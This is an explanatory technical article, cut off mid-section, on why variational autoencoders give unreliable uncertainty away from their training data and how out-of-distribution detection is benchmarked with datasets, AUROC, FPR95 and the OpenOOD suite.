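# Why variational autoencoders give unreliable uncertainty estimates away from the training data, and how out-of-distribution detection is tested

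## What a variational autoencoder learns and where its uncertainty appears

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a generative model that learns a probability distribution from a collection of examples, usually images, and can then produce new examples of the same kind. It consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses an input into a short vector of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from that code. A VAE outputs a probability distribution at both steps, where an ordinary autoencoder outputs single values, and it also gives every input an approximate likelihood. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the model and its training method.

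Although a VAE provides many probabilities, it often shows neither high uncertainty nor low likelihood for an input unlike anything in its training data.

A neural network gives an answer for any input of the right size, including a reading from a broken sensor or a picture of something absent from the training set, and the answer may not show that anything is wrong. Before VAEs existed, Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, identified such inputs as an important source of error in networks in routine use, and tested a numerical measure of novelty on a system for monitoring oil flow in pipelines. One simple rule is to fit a density model p(x) to the training inputs and refuse to make a prediction for any x whose density is too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trace this rule to Bishop.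 The rule assumes that where the density is low, the predicting network had too few examples to learn from. It should separate in-distribution inputs, which come from the same source as the training data, from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from somewhere else.

The simplest density models assign low density far from the training data almost by construction. A kernel density estimate, for example, puts a small bump of density on each training point, so the density has to fall as one moves away from all of them. Neural networks don't guarantee this, and *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, 2019) calls it a common misconception that deep generative models are immune to overconfidence because they model a density.

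### The model and its training objective

A VAE assumes that data arise in two steps. First, draw a code z from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior. Then draw an input x from a distribution p(x|z), which the decoder computes from z. In Kingma and Welling's worked example the prior is a standard Gaussian, so each entry of z independently has mean 0 and variance 1. For real-valued pixels the decoder outputs a mean and a variance per pixel; for black-and-white pixels it outputs the probability that each one is on. The likelihood of an input then adds up all the ways of producing it:

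p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

With a neural network inside the integral, nobody can compute this exactly. The same goes for the posterior p(z|x), the distribution over the codes that might have produced a given x. The encoder supplies a stand-in, q(z|x), usually a Gaussian with means μ(x) and standard deviations σ(x) that the network outputs for each input. Training maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

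ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The E stands for an average over codes z drawn from q(z|x). The first term is therefore the reconstruction term, and it is high when codes from the encoder lead the decoder to put high density on the original input. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a number that measures how far one distribution departs from another and that equals zero only when the two coincide. Here it charges the encoder for straying from the prior. Kingma and Welling also give the exact relation between the bound and the likelihood:

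log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

The gap between the log-likelihood and the ELBO is the KL divergence between the encoder's approximate posterior and the true posterior. A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood. The gap may be large on an unfamiliar input, because the encoder was trained on other inputs.

Training adjusts the weights of both networks to raise the sum of the ELBO over the training set. No term in the sum refers to inputs outside that set. Training constrains the density there only indirectly, because p(x) must integrate to 1. Raising the density in one place therefore lowers it in another, but the objective doesn't specify where.

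### One image through the model

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a VAE encodes a greyscale image of a boot as a code with only two entries. The image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixel values, each between 0 and 1.

The encoder outputs means μ = (1.2, −0.5) and standard deviations σ = (0.1, 0.3). To sample a code, we draw standard Gaussian noise ε and compute z = μ + σ·ε, entry by entry. If ε is (0.5, −1), the code is (1.25, −0.8). Sampling this way keeps the randomness in ε, outside the network, so we can calculate during training how a small change in μ or σ would change the result.

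The decoder turns the code into 784 means, which together form the reconstructed picture, and 784 variances. Suppose one pixel has the true value x = 0.8, and the decoder gives it a mean m = 0.7 and a standard deviation s = 0.1. Its contribution to the reconstruction term is the Gaussian log density

−½ log(2πs²) − (x − m)²/(2s²) ≈ 1.38 − 0.50 = 0.88

in natural-log units, or nats. With s = 0.5 the same pixel would contribute −0.25, and with s = 0.05 only 0.08. The best choice of s equals the actual error, which is how a decoder can learn a variance although no training example comes with one attached. If all 784 pixels did equally well, the reconstruction term would come to about 693 nats.

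For two Gaussians, the KL term has a closed form, ½ Σ(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), summed over the entries of the code. In this example, it is 3.4 nats, so this single draw of ε gives an ELBO estimate of about 689 nats. One draw per image was enough in Kingma and Welling's experiments, as long as each training step used a batch of about 100 images. The reconstruction term here is about two hundred times as large as the KL term. A real model has a longer code, but its reconstruction term still sums over every pixel.

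### Likelihood, density and bits per dimension

The pixel's score of 0.88 is the logarithm of 2.4, which is a density (probability per unit of pixel value) and so can exceed 1. Integrating a density over a range gives a probability. Over an interval 1/256 wide, about one brightness level, a density of 2.4 gives a probability of a little under 1%. The literature uses "likelihood" for both quantities. Nalisnick and colleagues stress that the density at a single point can't be interpreted as a probability, but like most people they still use the term "log-likelihood".

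Pixels in digital images take whole-number values from 0 to 255, so a continuous density can raise its score without limit, even on test images, by placing ever narrower spikes on those values. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes a remedy, which is to add uniform noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. Integrating the density over the unit cube of noisy versions of an original image then gives a proper probability for that image. By Jensen's inequality (the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average), the model's average log density on the noisy images never exceeds the average log-probability of the originals, so spikes can no longer raise the score without limit. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) still describes this practice as standard.

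To compare images of different sizes, researchers convert the result to bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

where D is the number of pixel values and lower means more likely. A 32 × 32 colour image has D = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. As *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) explains, the figure approximates the number of bits that a compression program built on the model would need for each colour value. A model that treated all 256 levels as equally likely would score exactly 8.

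A real example comes from Glow, a different type of generative model that computes its density exactly. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a small version on CIFAR-10, a standard set of colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured 3.464 bits per dimension on its test photographs. That is about 10,640 bits per image (3.464 × 3,072), compared with 24,576 bits uncompressed. In nats, the log-likelihood is about −7,376. Dividing by 3,072 makes large differences look small. If two images differ by 0.1 bits per dimension, they differ by 307 bits in total, so the model assigns one image a likelihood roughly 10⁹² times higher than the other. Even a difference of 0.01 means a factor of more than a billion.

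For a VAE, the ELBO gives only an upper bound on bits per dimension. Importance sampling gives a closer estimate. As Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato write it out, the method draws K codes z from the encoder and averages p(x|z)p(z)/q(z|x) over them. Results for "the likelihood of a VAE" may use either the bound or the estimate.

### Four places to read uncertainty

The encoder's variance, σ²(x), expresses how wide a range of codes is plausible for an input. To flag an unfamiliar image, it would have to widen, ideally to the prior's variance of 1, because such an image gives no good reason to prefer one code over another. But if the encoder returned the prior itself, the KL term would be zero, and anyone using that term to detect unfamiliar inputs would take the image for an ordinary one. The two measures can therefore give opposite results, even though both come from the same network. Even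 so, *Interpreting Rate-Distortion of Variational Autoencoder and Using Model Uncertainty for Anomaly Detection* (2020) proposes using the encoder alone, as simpler and more efficient than comparing the input with its reconstruction.

The decoder's variance is the spread around each reconstructed pixel. Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, expect a predicted variance to grow outside the region of the data, because the predicted mean is poor there. In a VAE, this growth would not be enough on its own to detect unusual images, because the decoder receives only the code, not the image. Even if the variance were large in every region of the code space without training data, it would stay small for an unusual image that the encoder had placed among the codes of training images.

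Bishop's rule uses the likelihood, or the ELBO in its place. The score has to rank nearly all unfamiliar inputs below nearly all familiar ones, so that a single threshold can divide them, but its absolute values need not be accurate. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this ranking in 2018 on VAEs and two other families of model, and found it reversed for several pairs of image collections.

The remaining measure is the reconstruction error, the difference between the input and the decoder's output. *Anomaly scores for generative models* (2019) describes it as the most popular anomaly score for neural networks. The paper gives the usual justification that the training data lie on a surface within the much larger space of possible inputs, the network learns to reproduce points on that surface, and anomalies lie off it. This also assumes that the network reproduces points off the surface badly,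 which training does not enforce. In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) trained a VAE with several layers of codes on pictures of clothing, and it reconstructed handwritten digits about as well as it did clothes.

These readings overlap. With a fixed decoder variance, the reconstruction term of the ELBO is the squared reconstruction error, rescaled and shifted by a constant. When the variance can change, the same error counts for less where the decoder predicts a larger variance. *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability* (An and Cho, 2015) bases its score on this idea and reports that the score outperformed those from ordinary autoencoders. However, the score depends on the decoder predicting a sensible variance for the input being scored.

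### Uncertainty about the weights

None of the four readings measures uncertainty about the model itself. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the observations, which more data of the same kind will not remove. In their example, a network that estimates distance from a photograph has little information for judging the distance to a featureless wall, however many walls the training set contains. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about which model produced the data, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Kendall and Gal conclude that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify examples from outside the training data.

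The usual way to represent epistemic uncertainty is to keep many plausible settings of the weights and see how far their predictions differ. The total variance of a prediction then has two parts:

total variance ≈ variance of the predicted means + average of the predicted variances

Suppose three settings of a decoder's weights fit the training data equally well, and for some pixel of a strange image they predict means of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, each with a variance of 0.01. The average predicted variance is 0.01 and the variance of the means is 0.06, so the total variance is 0.07, compared with 0.01 if only one of the three had been trained.

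A standard VAE learns a single value for each weight, so it does not represent uncertainty about its weights. The word "variational" and the "Bayes" in the title of Kingma and Welling's paper can mislead here, because the encoder approximates a distribution over codes. In their experiments, a small penalty on large weights acts as a prior, and training searches for the single most probable setting of the weights. An appendix derives a version with a distribution over the weights as well, but Kingma and Welling left experiments with it to future work. Drawing many codes for the same image does not capture uncertainty about the weights, since every code passes through the same decoder.

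Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato argue that many different density models can explain the same training set but may assign different densities to inputs far from it. Ordinary training picks one of these models and keeps no record of the others. If p(x) were correct, this uncertainty would disappear, because, as they acknowledge, perfect density estimators would all assign a low density to an OOD input.

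## How detection of unfamiliar inputs is measured

To test whether a VAE's variance, likelihood or reconstruction error can identify unfamiliar inputs, researchers need inputs they know are unfamiliar, which they usually take from a second dataset.

In the standard test, researchers train the model only on the training images of one dataset. They choose an OOD score, a single number per input that should be higher for less familiar inputs, such as the negative ELBO. They compute this score for the first dataset's held-out test images and for a second dataset's test images, then measure how well the scores separate the two groups. Havtorn and colleagues followed this procedure with their hierarchical VAEs, using all of the smaller test set and a random sample of the same size from the larger one.

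The familiar group has to consist of held-out images because a network can partly memorise its training set. If training images were used, a score might appear to detect unfamiliar kinds of image when it was only detecting images the network hadn't been trained on. Havtorn and colleagues checked for this and found that the training and test images of one dataset had the same distribution of scores, to within sampling error.

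### The datasets

Most tests of VAEs use a few datasets of very small images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 × 28 pixels. FashionMNIST uses the same format for pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has colour images of the same size, cut from photographs of house numbers. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, which researchers crop and shrink to fit their models.

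The two most common tests train on FashionMNIST and treat MNIST as unfamiliar, or train on CIFAR-10 and treat SVHN as unfamiliar. The images in each pair have the same size and number of colour channels, so a detector can't use those to separate the datasets, though a person can easily tell them apart. Researchers favour these pairs because likelihood is known to fail on them. For example, models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs often assign higher likelihood to SVHN's house numbers. When Havtorn and colleagues swapped the training and unfamiliar datasets in each pair, the ordinary likelihood bound detected the unfamiliar images correctly. A high score on one of the original pairs is therefore evidence that a method repairs a known failure, but much weaker evidence that it would recognise unfamiliar images in general.

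### AUROC and the other measures

Suppose a detector flags every input whose score exceeds a threshold, and OOD inputs are the positive class. The true positive rate is the fraction of OOD inputs that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the fraction of in-distribution inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve.

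The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input has a higher score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Suppose three OOD images score 9, 7 and 4, and three in-distribution images score 5, 3 and 2. The OOD image has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except the pair scoring 4 and 5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value far below 0.5 means that the score helps distinguish the two datasets but tends to rank them in the wrong order. For the FashionMNIST model of Havtorn and colleagues, the ordinary ELBO had an AUROC of 0.268 against MNIST, so in nearly three quarters of pairs of one clothing image and one digit, the digit had the higher ELBO. Reversing the score would give 0.732, but knowing to reverse it would require already having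 the digits.

A second measure, AUPRC, is the area under the curve that plots precision against the true positive rate, also called recall. Precision is the fraction of flagged inputs that are OOD. Random guessing gives an expected AUPRC equal to the share of OOD inputs in the test, which is 0.5 when the two groups are equally large. AUPRC values from tests with different shares of OOD inputs are therefore not comparable.

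The remaining common measure is the false positive rate at one point on the ROC curve. FPR95, also written FPR@95, is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. FPR80 uses the threshold where the true positive rate is 80%. Lower values are better for both.

An AUROC of 0.95 sounds nearly perfect, and a simple model of the scores shows why it isn't. Let both groups have Gaussian scores with standard deviation 1 and let their means lie a distance d apart. The difference between a random OOD score and a random in-distribution score then has mean d and standard deviation √2, so

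AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to d ≈ 2.33. To catch 95% of OOD inputs, the threshold has to sit 1.645 below their mean, which is only 0.68 above the in-distribution mean. About 25% of in-distribution inputs exceed it. If catching 80% is enough, the false alarms fall to about 7%, so a paper that reports FPR80 will look much better than one that reports FPR95 for the same detector. Bringing both kinds of error down to 5% takes an AUROC of about 0.99.

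Papers also differ on which class counts as positive. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the report on a widely used test suite, treats in-distribution inputs as positive, as does *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026). *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the report on the suite's next version, treats OOD inputs as positive. AUROC is the same under both conventions if the direction of the score is reversed along with the labels, but AUPRC and FPR95 generally differ.

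The equal-variance example gives the same FPR95 whichever class is treated as positive, because it is symmetrical. Suppose instead that in-distribution scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while OOD scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 2. To catch 95% of OOD inputs, the threshold must drop to −0.29, and 61% of in-distribution inputs lie above it. To accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, the threshold must be 1.645, and about 25% of OOD inputs fall below it. One paper could therefore report an FPR95 of 61% and another 25% for the same scores.

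### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

A test with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images is unlike most real uses. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 5% of familiar inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, it would flag 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, would be correct.

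On a balanced test set, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of 95%. AUROC and FPR95 don't reflect this difference because they don't depend on the proportion of unfamiliar inputs. For half the alarms to be right on the unbalanced data, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% without lowering the detection rate. An operator who has to inspect every alarm should therefore care mostly about the far left end of the ROC curve, which contributes very little to AUROC.

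### What counts as unfamiliar

Going from clothes to digits changes what the images depict. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe this as a semantic shift, where the new inputs belong to classes the model has no correct label for, as when a network that distinguishes cats from dogs is given a picture of an aeroplane. In a covariate shift, the old labels still apply but the inputs look different. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define it as a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs, while p(y|x), the distribution of labels given an input, stays the same. Their example is a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night.

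Researchers disagree on whether a detector should flag a covariate shift. Hodge and colleagues write about vehicles and robots, where such a shift may come from a blurred camera, fog thicker than the designers expected, or a temperature in Fahrenheit where the software assumes Celsius. An operator would want to know about any of these. Zhang and colleagues think a detector should not flag a blurry photograph of a dog, because a good classifier should still recognise the dog and a flag might stop it from answering. Their "full-spectrum" tests add corrupted images, images in other styles and newly collected photographs to the in-distribution group. With these images added, the AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10% on the harder ImageNet comparisons.

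Both positions make sense for their own application, but the choice between them is awkward for a VAE. An ordinary VAE learns p(x) without labels, and nothing in its training objective separates a change of lighting from a change of object. If a VAE trained on daytime photographs gave night-time ones a low likelihood, it would be modelling its data correctly but would still score worse on a full-spectrum test.

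Semantic shifts also vary in difficulty. In the first version of OpenOOD, near-OOD datasets differ from the training data only in what they depict, while far-OOD datasets also look obviously different. For a CIFAR-10 model, CIFAR-100 is near because it contains similar photographs of other kinds of objects, and MNIST is far. Zhang and colleagues could not apply this distinction cleanly to ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 varied classes, so they grouped the OOD datasets for ImageNet by how well existing detectors did on them.

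These detectors work with classifiers, and a VAE may struggle to detect unfamiliar inputs that a classifier detects easily. The 2023 version puts SVHN in the far, or easy, group for CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 and SVHN are one of the two pairs on which likelihood is known to fail.

Anomaly detection is a related task, but Li and colleagues point out that an anomaly may be a rare member of the training distribution. A very odd shoe in the FashionMNIST test set would be an anomaly, yet the standard out-of-distribution test would count flagging it as a false alarm.

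No score is best for detecting all unfamiliar inputs, because they can differ in so many ways. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best ranking orders inputs by the ratio of their density under the OOD distribution to their density under the in-distribution one. The training data provide no information about the OOD density. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that if OOD inputs are spread uniformly, the ratio depends only on the in-distribution density, and Bishop's rule of flagging low densities gives the highest possible AUROC. But uniformly random pixels look like static, unlike the photos of house numbers used in common tests, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the usual test pairs.

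### Single inputs and batches

Some methods score a group of inputs at once, which improves their results without any improvement in the model, because averaging reduces the spread of the scores. If the mean scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs differ by half a standard deviation, the formula above gives an AUROC of 0.64 for single inputs. Averaging the scores of 25 independent inputs from the same source divides the standard deviation by five, so the means are then 2.5 standard deviations apart and the AUROC rises to 0.96.

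Havtorn and colleagues object that a batch test has limited practical use because it requires either all the inputs in a batch to be OOD or none of them. This may hold for a camera that has gone out of focus, since every later image has the same problem, but not for a hospital that receives one unusual scan among hundreds of ordinary ones. An AUROC for batches should never be compared with one for single inputs.

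### The OpenOOD suite

OpenOOD is the main attempt to make results from different papers comparable. Yang and colleagues built it because researchers had been using different datasets and image processing, and some reported results only on datasets where their methods did well. The 2022 version covered 35 methods and nine benchmarks, four of them for OOD detection itself. Version 1.5 followed in June 2023 with more work on ImageNet and an online leaderboard. The leaderboard page, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), lists four standard benchmarks and two full-spectrum ones.

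| Training dataset | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200, ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K. SSB-hard consists of 49,000 images from 980 other categories of the wider ImageNet collection, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-selected images. The full-spectrum versions use the same OOD images and change only the in-distribution images.

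The suite compares ways of making an image classifier recognise unfamiliar inputs. Its main results are the average AUROC over the near group, the average over the far group, and the classifier's accuracy on familiar images. Zhang and colleagues found no method that performed best in every test. One method, ASH, removes much of the activity in a late layer of the classifier and simplifies the rest. Its far-OOD AUROC was 0.957 on ImageNet-1K but only 0.785 on CIFAR-10, where the simplest baseline, which uses the classifier's highest class probability as its score, reached 0.907.

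The suite was still a common reference in 2025 and 2026. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, describes it as a framework that standardises the choice of datasets. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use its test sets and, for the two CIFAR benchmarks, its pre-trained classifiers. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) takes some of its comparison figures from the leaderboard. *RankOOD* (2026) also reports near-OOD and far-OOD results, for 35 baselines. According to GitPedia's *OpenOOD*, a June 2026 copy of the project's repository, version 1.5 was still the latest release, but the list of supported methods had grown to more than 60.

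Harder tests have been built around ImageNet. Rozumnyi and colleagues collected 655 images from its validation set that had been given an ImageNet label by mistake, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". For every combination of model and detector they tested, a detector that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted at least 51% of the unfamiliar ones (an FPR95 of at least 51% under their convention).

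The 2022 version included no VAE. Zhang and colleagues state that version 1.5 leaves out methods based on generative models because such methods had not been shown to work at the scale of ImageNet, were generally less competitive, and often needed their own architectures and training. The methods named in the 2026 copy of the repository include no VAE either.

Outside researchers can still run a density model on the suite's data. Järve and colleagues did so with a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise step by step and, like a VAE, is trained on a lower bound on the likelihood. They fitted it to the internal features of a trained classifier instead of to pixels. The model's log-likelihood separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.869 when CIFAR-10 was the training data and 0.731 when CIFAR-100 was. The classifier had learned its features from labelled images,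 so these results are weak evidence about how a VAE trained only on pixels would perform.

Most of the evidence on VAEs comes from papers that chose their own dataset pairs, models and measures. AUROC values from different papers may differ because of any of these choices, so small differences between them deserve little weight.

### Setting a threshold without unfamiliar data

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a detector in use needs a single threshold. Havtorn and colleagues suggest choosing it from a tolerable false positive rate on in-distribution test data, which requires no OOD data. For example, someone who accepts a 5% false positive rate would score 10,000 held-out in-distribution images, sort the scores and set the threshold just below the 500 highest.

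This procedure matches FPR95 only when in-distribution inputs count as positive, because the threshold then depends on in-distribution images alone. If OOD inputs count as positive, the threshold must be set to flag 95% of a particular OOD dataset, so nobody can set it before seeing that dataset.

Stricter thresholds need more held-out data. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, only 10 of the 10,000 images lie above the threshold, and chance alone makes that count vary by about three in either direction, so the true rate could easily be a third higher or lower than intended. Using several scores raises the false alarm rate. Havtorn and colleagues propose comparing an input with the familiar data at each level of their model's hierarchy and flagging it if it stands out at any level. With three independent scores, each with a 5% false alarm rate, about 14% of familiar inputs would trigger at least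 one alarm.

The method also assumes that familiar inputs keep the same distribution after deployment. If the lighting in the images changes, for example, the false alarm rate can change too. Even without such a change, the method controls only false alarms. The fraction of unfamiliar inputs it misses depends on their scores, which cannot be predicted from familiar data. If the detector scores unfamiliar inputs as more ordinary than familiar ones, a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate would still flag about 5% of familiar images, but it would miss almost all unfamiliar ones.

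Many detectors have settings besides the threshold, and these are harder to choose without examples of what to detect. Zhang and colleagues set aside OOD validation images whose categories do not overlap with those in the test, such as 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes. Pasarkar and Dieng use images of synthetic Gaussian noise instead. Using noise keeps the OOD test images out of the tuning, but noise looks nothing like a photograph, so the settings that detect it best may not work best on near-OOD images.

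## Why the decoder's variance is arbitrary away from the data

In practice, the decoder's variance does not reliably grow away from the training data, so it is not a dependable OOD score. It is often too small even near the data. Any network that predicts both a mean and a variance has this problem, so some of the clearest evidence comes from ordinary regression, where one can plot the prediction next to the truth.

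### Fitting a mean and a variance together

For each pixel x, training adjusts the predicted mean m and standard deviation s to raise the Gaussian log density from the boot example, −½ log(2πs²) − (x − m)²/(2s²). Its slopes are

∂/∂m = (x − m)/s²

∂/∂(log s²) = ½[(x − m)²/s² − 1]

The mean therefore moves towards the true value. The variance rises if the squared error is larger than s² and falls if it is smaller. The variance settles at the average squared error over the training pixels for which the decoder makes roughly the same prediction.

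This formula penalizes overconfidence heavily. If the error is 1 and the predicted standard deviation is 0.1, the pixel scores 1.4 − 50 = −48.6 nats. With a standard deviation of 1, the best choice for that error, it scores −1.4. A standard deviation ten times too small therefore lowers the score by 47 nats, while one ten times too large (s = 10) lowers it by only 1.8. This asymmetry should push predicted variances up where the mean is unreliable, but only at training inputs, because training applies the penalty nowhere else.

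### Too little variance near the data

Detlefsen and colleagues tested the method in 2019 on data with known noise. They drew x uniformly between 0 and 10 and set

y = x·sin(x) + 0.3·ε₁ + 0.3·x·ε₂

where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent standard Gaussian noise. The true standard deviation of the noise grows from 0.3 at x = 0 to about 3 at x = 10. One network predicted the mean and another the variance, and training maximised the log density above. The predicted mean followed the true curve almost perfectly. The predicted variance was clearly too small between 0 and 10, and outside that range it failed to increase, although the mean there was poor.

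Part of the underestimate arises because a single observation can't determine both a mean and a variance. If the mean passes through the observation, the error is zero and so is the best-fitting variance. With two observations, the best-fitting mean lies halfway between them, and their squared distance from it is on average half the true variance. Statisticians correct for this by dividing by N − 1 instead of N, which leaves the estimate undefined when N = 1. A flexible network has the same problem wherever it has only a few training points to fit.

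The usual training procedure makes this worse because each update uses a small random batch, in which a point may have no near neighbours. Detlefsen and colleagues show that all the information in such a point then goes into estimating the mean, leaving none for the variance. They build batches from groups of neighbouring points and reweight each point to correct for the uneven sampling. They also update the mean and variance networks at separate times. With the mean held fixed, the squared error of a single observation gives an estimate of the variance, but this estimate is noisy. For Gaussian data, it falls below the true variance 68% of the time.

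A decoder can allow for errors in its predicted variance by predicting a distribution over variances instead of a single value. Averaging Gaussians over that distribution gives a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. For an error of 1, a Student-t with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.1 gives a log-density of −5.8 nats, compared with −48.6 for a Gaussian of the same scale. Heavier tails reduce the penalty for a wrong variance, but a network still has to predict the scale, so the problem of extrapolation remains.

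Another fault is that the slope for the mean contains the factor 1/s², so the same error produces a slope 100 times as large where s = 0.1 as where s = 1. Detlefsen and colleagues credit this observation to Nix and Weigend, who proposed such networks in 1994. These larger slopes make low-noise regions dominate training. Where the mean fits badly at first, the variance also grows to account for the error, and the larger variance reduces the slope that would have improved the mean. For this reason Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, followed what they call a common trick, training the mean with a constant variance and fitting the variance last.

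### A likelihood with no upper limit

A decoder that can shrink its variance to zero can also raise its likelihood to infinity. Mattei and Frellsen (2018), in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models*, prove this with a decoder that has only one hidden unit. Its mean ignores the code and always equals one particular training image, xᵢ. Its variance is the same for every pixel:

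s²(z) = exp(α·tanh(α·w·z) − α)

Here w is a fixed direction in the space of codes, and α is a positive number that grows without limit. Where w·z is positive, the tanh and the variance both approach 1. Where w·z is negative, the tanh approaches −1 and the variance shrinks to zero as exp(−2α).

Under a standard Gaussian prior, each side holds half of the probability, so the model is close to an equal mixture of a broad Gaussian and an extremely narrow one, both centred on xᵢ. The broad Gaussian keeps the log-likelihood of every other training image above a fixed level, while the narrow one makes the density at xᵢ grow without bound as α increases. For an image of 784 pixels, raising α by 1 adds about 784 nats to the log-density at xᵢ. Yet the model is useless because it can only generate xᵢ plus noise.

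Mattei and Frellsen argue that virtually any flexible decoder without a limit on its variance has the same defect, and that training on a tight bound is likely to lead to these bad solutions unless it is constrained. Consistent with this, Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2021) report in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* that decoders with a separate variance for each pixel often diverged very quickly, because the network predicted certain pixels with extreme confidence.

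Adding a small constant ξ to the variance that the network outputs puts a ceiling on the likelihood. Because no variance can then fall below ξ, the log-likelihood of n images with p pixels each cannot exceed −(np/2)·log(2πξ). With a minimum standard deviation of 0.01, for example, the log-likelihood of a 784-pixel image is at most about 2,890 nats. Decoders for black-and-white pixels don't need this floor, because they output probabilities, which never exceed 1. Adding uniform noise to pixel values, as Theis, van den Oord and Bethge recommend, also removes the gain in likelihood from ever narrower spikes.

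A floor on the variance prevents infinite densities, but it does not make the variance increase away from the training data. A floor low enough for the decoder to fit training images sharply also lets it make wrong predictions with small variance elsewhere.

### Codes that training never reaches

The ELBO evaluates the decoder only at codes that the encoder produces for training images, and its KL term does not involve the decoder. If the encoder almost never produces a code, the decoder's variance at that code has almost no effect on the objective. That variance is a by-product of weights that training fitted for other codes.

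The decoder in Kingma and Welling's original paper shows how arbitrary the variance can be. As Mattei and Frellsen write it out, the logarithm of each pixel's variance is a weighted sum of tanh units plus a constant. Far from the origin of the latent space, in almost any direction, every unit approaches +1 or −1, so the log variance levels off at the sum of the weights with those signs, plus the constant. The weights were chosen to best fit the training images, so this limit may be large in one direction and strongly negative in another.

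Maps of the variance over two-dimensional codes confirm this. In an example from Arvanitidis and colleagues, the variance in regions without data was sometimes high and sometimes low, and did not match the decoder's uncertainty or error. Detlefsen and colleagues mapped the two-moons toy dataset, whose points form two interlocking crescents, into four dimensions. They chose mappings that are hard for small networks to learn, so that a decoder could compensate only with a meaningful variance. They then summed the four predicted variances at each point on a grid of codes. For a standard VAE, the sum was low along the crescents and arbitrary elsewhere.

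Miani, Warburg and colleagues (2022), in *Laplacian Autoencoders for Learning Stochastic Representations*, found a worse pattern on MNIST. Their VAE predicted high variance along the edges of the digits, which is reasonable because the exact position of an edge is hard to predict. But it predicted its smallest variances far from the data. A detector that used this variance as an OOD score would have given its lowest scores to points in those regions.

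An arbitrary variance away from the data does not maximise the likelihood. Since p(x) averages over all codes, a VAE is an infinite mixture of Gaussians, with weights fixed by the prior. A Gaussian whose mean is far from every training image contributes almost nothing to their density if it is narrow, and more if it is broad. Miani and colleagues fit only the variances of a small mixture, keeping its means and weights fixed, and show that the Gaussians far from the data widen while the one close to the data narrows. Maximising the exact likelihood would therefore tend to raise a VAE's variance far from the data, but training with the ELBO removes this pressure because it samples codes from the encoder instead of the prior.

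### Variance that grows with distance

One family of repairs overrides the network's extrapolation with a rule based on distance. Arvanitidis and colleagues model the precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, with a radial basis function network. For each pixel it has the form

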